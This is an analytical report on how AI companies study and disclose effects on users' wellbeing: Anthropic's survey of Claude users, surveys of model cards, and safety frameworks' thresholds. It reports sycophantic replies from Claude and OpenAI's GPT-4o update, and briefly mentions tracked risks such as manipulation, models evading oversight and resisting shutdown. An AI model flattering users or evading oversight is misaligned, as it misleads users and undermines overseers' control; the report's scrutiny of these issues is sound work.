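On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published *Wellbeing and AI use*, for which it surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. An AI interviewer also asked participants about their skills, their relationships and their attitude to AI, and the researchers linked the answers to records of how each person used Claude. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarises the 47-page report in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) (roughly, "Has AI made your life better?").

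Anthropic measured wellbeing in four ways:

| Measure | What the questions cover | Positive in March | Correlation with deliberate use | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How well life is going overall | 70% | 0.17 | No significant change |
| Capability | Taking on bigger challenges than a year ago, building skills, confidence in one's work, working well with others | 92% | 0.21 | Fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
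| Self-knowledge | Knowing what one believes and why, relying on one's own judgement | 85% | 0.36 | No significant change |
| Relationships | Connection with other people | 60% | 0.29 | No significant change |

Users' life satisfaction was close to the level that the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, finds in the general public. Claude could still affect it. If Claude attracts people who are more satisfied than average and makes them slightly less so, their satisfaction could match the general public's.

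#### Deliberate use and amount of use

The clearest pattern was that people who scored higher on intentionality, Anthropic's term for using AI on purpose and feeling in control of that use, also scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing. In March, 86% said their use was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used AI, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit.

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 13% for self-knowledge, the strongest link, and 3% for life satisfaction. When Anthropic adjusted for some people's habit of giving high marks to everything, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the other two weakened.

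Even the link with self-knowledge may come partly from the questions themselves. A woman who agrees that she relies on her own judgement will probably also agree that her use of AI is a considered choice, because the two statements are so alike. Anthropic's own explanations mostly focus on users' traits and circumstances. People who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal iFeng (凤凰网), presents deliberate use as the reason experienced users get stronger while young users struggle. Anthropic's data don't support that claim, because the study didn't assign participants to use Claude more deliberately and so can't show that this would help them.

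Time spent on Claude.ai, days active, number of conversations and months since joining had almost no correlation with any of the four measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing either, but these groups are small. The top 1% of 2,192 people is about 22. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points (an assumed figure), their average would be uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, which could hide substantially lower wellbeing.

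People who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more heavily were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. Income could explain this, since well-paid people may both use the tool more and be more satisfied with their lives.

Imprecise questions can't explain why the answers showed no link with time spent on Claude.ai. Anthropic wrote the questions itself, and 凤凰网 reports that their internal consistency (how closely the answers within one measure agree) was only 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Such imprecision shrinks a correlation but doesn't remove it. With a consistency of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.30 with the amount of use would still appear as about 0.24.

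An effect can exist even without a correlation. The logs cover only Claude, so someone who appears in them as a light user may spend hours a day on ChatGPT. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for instance if long sessions help a programmer finish a project but keep a lonely student at home. Anthropic makes a similar point about the changes between March and September, which were mostly unrelated to changes in use.

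#### The fall in felt capability

Of the four measures, only capability changed significantly, falling by 0.09 points. If the score is an average of four answers, that equals 36 in every 100 people marking one answer a point lower, with all other answers unchanged. The largest fall, 0.12 points, was on the statement about building new knowledge and skills. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly than before.

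Among people aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27 points, equivalent to each person marking one answer a point lower. This group also used AI least deliberately, scoring 3.54 out of 5 for intentionality, compared with 4.50 for people aged 65 and over. In the 535 interviews about skills, 25% of 18- to 24-year-olds described at least one skill that had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

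Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained why young people felt less capable in September than in March. 凤凰网 reports that those who used it more in September than in March felt slightly more capable. Another possible explanation is the time of year, since many young people start a course or a new job in September, and a beginner surrounded by more experienced colleagues may well feel less capable.

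A comparison group of young people who didn't use AI could have separated these explanations, but Anthropic had none. If that group's scores had also fallen by 0.27 points, Claude would be an unlikely cause, and if they had stayed level, the start of term would be an unlikely one. Anthropic also did not test anyone's skills. According to 凤凰网, the company now plans to follow a broader group of young people from outside its user base.

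The interviews suggest that people can lose skills without feeling less capable. Of the people interviewed about skills, 80% said they had gained or improved at least one, and 15% described a decline. Those who described a decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic's explanation is that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code by hand might feel as capable as ever because they can still deliver the program. Anthropic classified 69% of the new skills people described, and 39% of the improvements to existing skills, as dependent on AI.

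In the logs from the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's included a clearly sycophantic reply from Claude, partly because men and women talked about different things. By September the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic credits partly to its work on the models. Despite this drop, none of the four wellbeing scores rose significantly. Six months may be too short for a benefit to appear, or sycophancy may matter only to a few users.

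#### Who is missing

The sample contains no children and no one who had stopped using Claude before March, perhaps because it wasn't helping them. People in a mental health crisis are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire, and people who volunteer for a study of AI may like AI more than most. In the interviews, 80% of participants had a positive attitude to AI.

The largest gap is that 1,568 of the 2,192 participants dropped out between the two surveys. The 0.09-point fall in felt capability therefore describes only those who stayed. If it had fallen by a hypothetical 0.3 points among those who left, the average fall for the whole group would have been 0.24. People whose lives had got worse may have been the least inclined to answer the second survey.

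*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports two outside reactions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could easily have used validated questions, and doubted that the results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, who teaches psychology at Stetson University, pointed out that Anthropic was studying its own product, but found the results consistent with his own observations. Anthropic chose the questions and the participants, and it has a commercial interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. To its credit, it reported the fall among young adults.

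### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Study | Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT, March 2025 | Randomised trial | Effects of voice and type of conversation over four weeks | Whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it | Joint post and a paper |
| OpenAI and MIT, March 2025 | Logs with a survey | How common emotional use is | What it does to people | Joint post and a paper |
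| OpenAI, October 2025 | Logs | Roughly how many users show signs of a crisis | Whether ChatGPT contributed | Company post |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Logs | How often conversations put judgement at risk | What happened to the users afterwards | Company post and a paper |
| Zhang and colleagues, August 2026 | Survey with donated chats | Which companion users have lower wellbeing | Whether the app lowered it | *Nature Human Behaviour* |
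| Anthropic, December 2026 | Repeated survey, interviews and logs | How users' wellbeing changed, and what it correlates with | What caused the change | Company post and a 47-page report |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own studies separately from their system cards. The survey of Claude users came out three weeks after the latest Claude card. The older studies were available when the companies wrote their cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but the mental health pages of those cards contain only test results and comments on them.

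In both companies' logs, the most serious cases are a tiny share of use but still involve a great many people. The studies also found that effects vary with the person and the kind of use. The MIT researchers found worse outcomes among people who saw the chatbot as a friend, Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who used one for companionship, and Anthropic found that habits and attitudes were more closely linked to wellbeing than hours of use were. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how chatbots affect the people most at risk.

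The studies disagree about whether heavier use is linked to worse outcomes. In the MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT longest each day had worse outcomes. In a Harvard-led study that Faisal mentions, daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Anthropic found almost no link between wellbeing and time on Claude. All three results are correlations among people who chose how much to use AI, and the groups differ, since many Claude users are programmers at work. Zhao and colleagues' trial deserves more weight because it chose at random who gave up AI for longer. It points to a small harm from ordinary use, which could easily go unnoticed in Anthropic's data. Of the people Anthropic interviewed about relationships, 48% thought AI had not changed theirs, and 7% said they now turned to it instead of asking other people for help.

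The evidence on confiding in a chatbot is also mixed. In both the MIT trial and the Character.AI survey, personal conversations were associated with loneliness or lower wellbeing, but in the trial they were also associated with less emotional dependence. The settings were very different because the MIT researchers gave people subjects to discuss with a general assistant, while Character.AI's users had sought out a companion. The best way to find out whether confiding causes harm would be a trial that assigned willing users of a companion app to confide in it more or less often.

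Most Claude users believe they have gained skills, but Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after a few minutes of AI help. Both can be true, because Anthropic asked people how capable they felt while they still had Claude, whereas Liu and colleagues tested what people could do without AI. The disagreement matters most for people aged 18 to 24, who are still learning skills that older users acquired before chatbots existed. Testing the same young people twice without AI, six months apart, would show whether their skills had declined or only their confidence.

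## What counts as an omission, and what surveys of the documents found

Someone who read only the mental health pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 might assume that the company had never asked users about their wellbeing, although its survey had begun six months earlier. A result can be missing from a card for four reasons: nobody measured it, the company measured it and kept the answer private, the company published it elsewhere, or the question doesn't apply to the model. Only the second is concealment, and a reader can't tell from the card alone which reason applies.

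### Four explanations for a gap

OpenAI had no sycophancy score to publish for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it didn't test for sycophancy before release. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI admitted it after the update went wrong. When a developer makes no such admission, outsiders can still check whether a usable test exists. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten representatives of AI developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, and one said that most kinds of social impact have no meaningful evaluations and that designing them is "incredibly time consuming". But a company may not use a test even when one exists. Anthropic already had a sycophancy test before OpenAI released its update.

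A withheld result is easiest to spot when the company mentions the test, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro. More often, outsiders have to infer that a figure exists. A company that runs a chat app can count its monthly users, so if it doesn't publish that number, it has almost certainly chosen not to. Past disclosures are another clue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, reports that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company evidently knew how to estimate these figures, though it may not have done so again. One developer told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, so they "just don't report anything".

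Some information missing from model cards is published elsewhere. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, for example, is on a website, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, therefore did not count it when they examined the cards of 500 models and found usage policies for 106 (21%). Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, so including its policy would raise the share to 40%.

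To rule out this explanation, an outsider has to search the company's websites, papers and blog posts, where it is easy to miss things. Wan and colleagues gathered evidence on six companies themselves and also had an AI agent search for it. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant material the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the index's 100 questions, and missed material they had found on 8.

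Some questions don't apply to every model. Several companies told the index's researchers in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data, so they had nothing to report about workers' pay. A score for emotional reliance would make little sense for Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing speech. Outsiders can judge whether a question applies from what a model does. The company's description of its users is a less reliable guide, since a teenager can lie about their age to use an app meant for adults.

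Asking the company is the quickest way to distinguish these cases. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to what they had disclosed on about 19 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. The researchers also gave credit to companies that said they lacked a figure and named the supplier that had it. But if a company says it never measured something, an outsider can't verify this without access to its records.

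### Which parts of a card developers fill in

Most surveys of model cards have used Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed a snapshot of the site from October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and the models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers wrote software that identified sections by keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, and counted how many cards had each one.

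| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had built a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Popular models had more complete cards, but even in the top 100, most cards had no section on limitations.

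*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined far fewer cards but checked each against more requirements. It compiled 43 ethical requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation formats and earlier research on model cards, then recorded which of them ten cards met. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the trending cards together covered 11.

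All ten cards had information on the quality of the model's data, training or results. None covered the three requirements on user autonomy: explaining how users learn that they are dealing with an AI, how the model helps them decide without manipulating them, and how a person can override it. These requirements appeared only in the guidelines, not in the documentation formats, including the nine-section model card. But a requirement about manipulation hardly applies to some of the ten models, which included a speech transcriber, an image generator and a program that classifies the mood of a sentence. Recording the information as "present" or "absent" doesn't show whether the requirement applies.

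By December 2025, researchers had automated this work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3. For each topic, its software searched the web for public documents, and three AI models labelled the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent. The majority label decided the score, and the topics had different weights, totalling 100 points.

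Mamirov and colleagues report that the 50 models lost the most points in tests for deceptive behaviour (148 out of 200), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each topic was worth 4 points per model. Some leading companies scored about 80% overall, while most providers scored below 60%.

### Popularity, downloads and the developer's habits

Chae and colleagues tested whether more popular models have more detailed cards, as might be expected if customers wanted detail. They studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face in January 2026. They searched the cards for words, such as "privacy" and "hallucination", associated with 12 kinds of risk in a US government framework. A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words its card contained. The developer's identity was a much better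 predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words, and Qwen's contained few.

This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found fuller cards for popular models. But Chae and colleagues looked only at very popular models, and differences in popularity among them may matter less than the difference between a widely used model and an obscure one. The 500 cards also don't represent 500 separate decisions. A developer with dozens of models can reuse the same text for many of them, which makes that developer's habits more visible in the sample.

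Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. In November 2022, one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change.

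| Group | Change in weekly downloads after new cards | Change in similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models | +29.0% | No significant change |
| 26 models | +2.2% | +2.4% |

The new cards apparently increased downloads a lot in the smaller group but not in the larger one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger group. This isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the two sets of cards only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. The comparison models also went through the same holiday. The experiment is weak evidence that documentation increases downloads, and it didn't measure whether anyone who downloaded a model read its card or used the model more safely as a result.

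### How companies report use and impact

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies rather than individual cards, and it accepts information from any public source. For the December 2025 edition, the latest, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was 41, and scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

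The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were entirely new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team also made the standards stricter for several indicators. Still, some companies seem to have become more secretive. Meta fell from 60 points to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while Amazon was scored on the same new indicators and lost only 2 points.

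Companies averaged 69% on both their release practices and their rules for users. They did much worse on indicators about what happens after release, averaging 25% on usage data and 29% on impact.

| Company | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

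The companies with the most popular consumer chatbots disclosed little about how people used them. Even a full score for "impact" would reveal almost nothing about how that use affected people. Six of the seven impact indicators concern exposure: which products use the model, how many people use those products each month, how use divides between consumers and businesses, and which companies and governments are the main customers. The seventh covers whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. None covers harm to users, so a company could score 100 on the whole index without having checked whether its chatbot made anyone lonelier.

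### What developers report and what outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues compared first-party evaluation, which developers do themselves, with third-party evaluation by outside bodies. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The scoring covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

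First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64, but the way the researchers found the reports probably exaggerates this difference. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias entered the sample because it contained results on bias. They scored a developer's release report on all seven subjects, including any it left out. If a developer published excellent results on two subjects and nothing on the other five, its report would average 0.86, while two outside papers with equally good results on the same two subjects would average 3.

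Outsiders produced detailed work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study by prompting a model and examining its answers. They could learn little about labour conditions, costs or energy use without figures from the developer. Developers mentioned data and moderation labour in only 8% of their release reports, and almost no outside studies examined it.

Similarly, outsiders such as Transluce or Zhao and colleagues can study effects on users with their own tests and trials, but if a company publishes nothing from its logs, they can't supply the missing information.

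Some developers' reporting has also become less detailed. Meta reported thorough results on bias for its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already reported on these subjects, so a lack of suitable methods can't fully explain the decline.

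*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues, uses an existing scheme that separates a model's properties from its consequences for people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. The paper covers only the properties because developers control them and can often assess them without knowing where customers will use the model.

### Presence and quality

Most of these surveys measure whether a card mentions a subject, which is only loosely related to how well the card covers it. Chae and colleagues found words from their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256 of 500 cards. But that list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count. The number of cards that discuss weapons is probably much lower.

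Counting filled sections has the same weakness. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact that Liang and colleagues found, 542 seem to have come from tools that generate part of the card automatically, so the developers may never have thought about the subject.

Searches can also miss information that appears under an unexpected heading. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This may partly explain why Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15% of cards, while Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation results in more than 90% of a sample of 100. The samples were also very different and about three years apart, so the figures don't show how much documentation improved.

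The choice of questions can greatly change a company's score. xAI scored about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* and 14 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index, both published in December 2025. The Atlas gave 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and serious risks. The Index also covered training data, computing power, customers and company practices, and it scored an older xAI model, Grok 3. The Atlas's reliance on AI judges may also have contributed to the gap, as the paper does not report checking their labels against human ones.

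Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether it was sound. A company could therefore get the top mark for fully explaining a test that used an unrealistic simulated user and an unreliable judge.

The surveys are even less useful for judging how cards treat users' wellbeing, because most are too old and they include few questions about it.

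| Survey | Documents examined | Items closest to users' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Hugging Face cards, October 2022 | None |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | Ten cards, up to early 2025 | 3 of 43 requirements, on user autonomy |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies and their main models as of May 2025 | One of 100 indicators, on the benefits of releasing the model |
| Reuel and colleagues | Reports collected from July to October 2025 | None, because effects on people were out of scope |
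| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documents up to December 2025 | 10 of 100 points, for child safety, manipulation and sycophancy |
| Chae and colleagues | Open-weight models, January 2026 | A few keywords, such as those for over-reliance and treating AI as human |

The first three surveys in the table examined models or cards from before OpenAI's first emotional reliance tests in late October 2025. Reuel and colleagues had almost finished collecting reports by then. Mamirov and colleagues did their survey later, but their scheme has no item for such tests. Chae and colleagues' sample excludes ChatGPT and Claude because their models aren't open-weight.

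None of the surveys therefore covers the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2026. Critics can cite the surveys as evidence that developers across the industry have neglected limitations and disclosed little about use after release, but not as evidence that the leading cards leave out distressed users. None of the surveys includes a count of cards that contain an effect measure, so anyone who wants that number has to read the cards one by one.

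## What company policies promise about users

A card reports how a model did on a test, but the company's policies determine whether a bad result has to change anything. Developers make promises in safety frameworks, behaviour specifications, and the rules and features of their products. Only safety frameworks routinely tie a result to a consequence, such as a delayed release, and they deal almost entirely with catastrophes.

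### Which harms have thresholds

Anthropic released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July and still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more than a year older, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

| Company | Dangers with a threshold | How bad the harm must be | Where other harms belong |
|---|---|---|---|
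| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, known or new; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, for example | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves AI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Model Spec, usage policies and other safety work |
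| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that evade oversight | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | Google's other responsibility practices |

None of the three companies has a threshold for emotional reliance, worsening mental health or lost skills.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to this evidence and to the Hugging Face incident.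 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

A bad score on emotional reliance has no such consequence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna even though it failed that test among under-18s far more often than its predecessor did.

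Even the thresholds for catastrophic risk leave the companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

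Anthropic has loosened its commitments. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

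### Persuasion and manipulation

Safety frameworks have come closest to covering effects on users when they address persuasion. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion and rated its risk on four levels, from Low to Critical. In practice only the upper levels mattered because, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, everyone accepted the release of Medium-risk models.

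OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025, when it introduced five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. It concluded that persuasion did not meet them, without specifying which ones it failed, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Applying the same criteria to emotional reliance shows how they exclude most harms to users:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does emotional reliance qualify? |
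|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Probably, since a chatbot can isolate someone or encourage self-harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, because current tests grade replies |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage | Possibly, because of the number of users |
| Net new | Harm that the tools of 2021 could not cause in the same way or at the same scale | Arguable, since companion apps existed but had fewer users |
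| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly not, because it builds slowly and the company can change the model |

The severity criterion is easier to meet than it looks. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. If ChatGPT's replies led one in 500 of them (a hypothetical rate) to serious injury or death, that would be 2,400 people. The fifth criterion is much harder to meet because it fits harms like the release of a virus better than a habit that develops over six months.

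OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, investigations of influence operations, and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It also promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional wellbeing. Unlike the document that previously covered persuasion, these measures generally can't delay a release.

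Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem, because persuasion means changing people's minds and the update made ChatGPT agree with what users already thought.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The company still calls this threshold exploratory. It also recommends against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

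The tests behind this threshold measure effects on people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the new tests involved human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a version without AI, a model not explicitly told to steer them, or a model that was. Researchers then measured attitudes again and looked at how people behaved to assess the model's "efficacy", or how far it changed people. They also measured its "propensity", or how readily it used manipulative tactics.

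A safety threshold can therefore depend on a measure of a model's effects. But Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. That would include a fraudster who uses a chatbot to talk pensioners out of their savings, but not a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely man more isolated without anyone intending it, even if the same thing happened to many others.

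Anthropic has no separate threshold for manipulation. Its recommendations on misalignment address manipulation as it relates to catastrophic risk, not its effect on users. Under them, evidence that a model doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate users can support the argument that it won't help bring about a catastrophe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organised around much the same subjects. OpenAI has not announced plans for a threshold for harm to users. It also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework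 as still the foundation of its approach.

### What the behaviour specifications ask of a model

Behaviour specifications set much higher standards for how models should treat users than safety frameworks do. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. It accepts reliance on Claude, provided users would endorse it on reflection. A programmer may be happy never to learn how a piece of code works, but a student who wanted to learn may later regret having Claude write it for her.

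*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including "human agency" and "care". The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover. This may well produce better replies, but it makes compliance harder to check. Graders are less likely to agree on whether a model showed care than on whether it gave the number of a crisis line, unless they have a list of criteria for care.

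The cards report tests of parts of these promises. OpenAI's emotional reliance test checks for replies that break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment, so a pass means the model avoided forbidden behaviour. MentalHealthBench's criteria also reward helpful replies. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests cover care for people in acute distress, but its cards have no separate score for emotional reliance.

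To find out whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on an AI, a developer has to ask real people, preferably some time later, because simulated users can't test this. Anthropic has evidence of this kind, from users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and from its survey questions about deliberate use, but it published both outside the cards. That evidence is much closer to the constitution's standard than a score for single messages about suicide.

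A behaviour specification sets a target, but missing it doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI afterwards promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even without numerical evidence. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to a release threshold for user harm. Somebody must still judge whether a problem is serious enough, and outsiders can't check that judgement because OpenAI has set no pass mark.

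### Product rules and promises

Usage policies mostly restrict what customers may do. According to its framework, Anthropic addresses non-catastrophic harms through its Usage Policy and its societal impacts research. Anthropic can use the policy to forbid a customer from building a dangerous app, and its researchers can find that young users feel less capable. Neither the policy nor the research commits Anthropic to changing Claude or delaying a model's release because of such a finding.

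Product commitments do bind the developer, and outsiders can check some of them. OpenAI made several in the autumn of 2025:

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which follows safety rules more consistently | OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models |
| Strengthen protections for teenagers | OpenAI has special rules and tests for under-18s, but Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised |
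| Add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models | Later cards include these subjects |

OpenAI made the first promise in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* and the third in its October post on sensitive conversations. In the October post, it also said it had added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions.

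OpenAI kept its promise about testing. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers mental health and emotional reliance alongside self-harm, and the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna includes emotional reliance scores for users under 18. The first results show that the commitment was worth making. In OpenAI's table, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed 65.3% of the cases on threatening harassment and 87.4% of those on suicidal intent. It did worst on two subjects that OpenAI had not been routinely testing, passing about half of the cases on emotional reliance and just over a quarter of those on mental health.

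OpenAI promised only to run the tests, so it could comply and still release a model with any score. Similarly, it keeps its promise of break reminders once the message appears on the screen. To know whether the reminders help, OpenAI would have to compare people who see them with people who don't, and check whether those who see them stop sooner, sleep better or simply dismiss the message.

### Should harm to users delay a release?

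Companies have good reasons to reserve formal thresholds for catastrophes. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important. A long list of thresholds could turn the process into paperwork. Mistakes with chatbots are also easier to reverse than the release of a virus, which cannot be undone. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing the GPT-4o update after four days.

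The two kinds of danger also require different tests. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because it wants to know the most an attacker could get out of it. It can do this before release. Harm to users depends on how the finished product normally behaves, who uses it and for how long, and some harm takes months to appear.

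A strict limit on one score could also make the product worse. Engineers under pressure to pass an emotional reliance test might produce a model that answers every sad message with a helpline number. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less validating in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Developers can't use a single pass mark to decide how warm a chatbot should be, because they have to weigh such losses against the risk of dependence.

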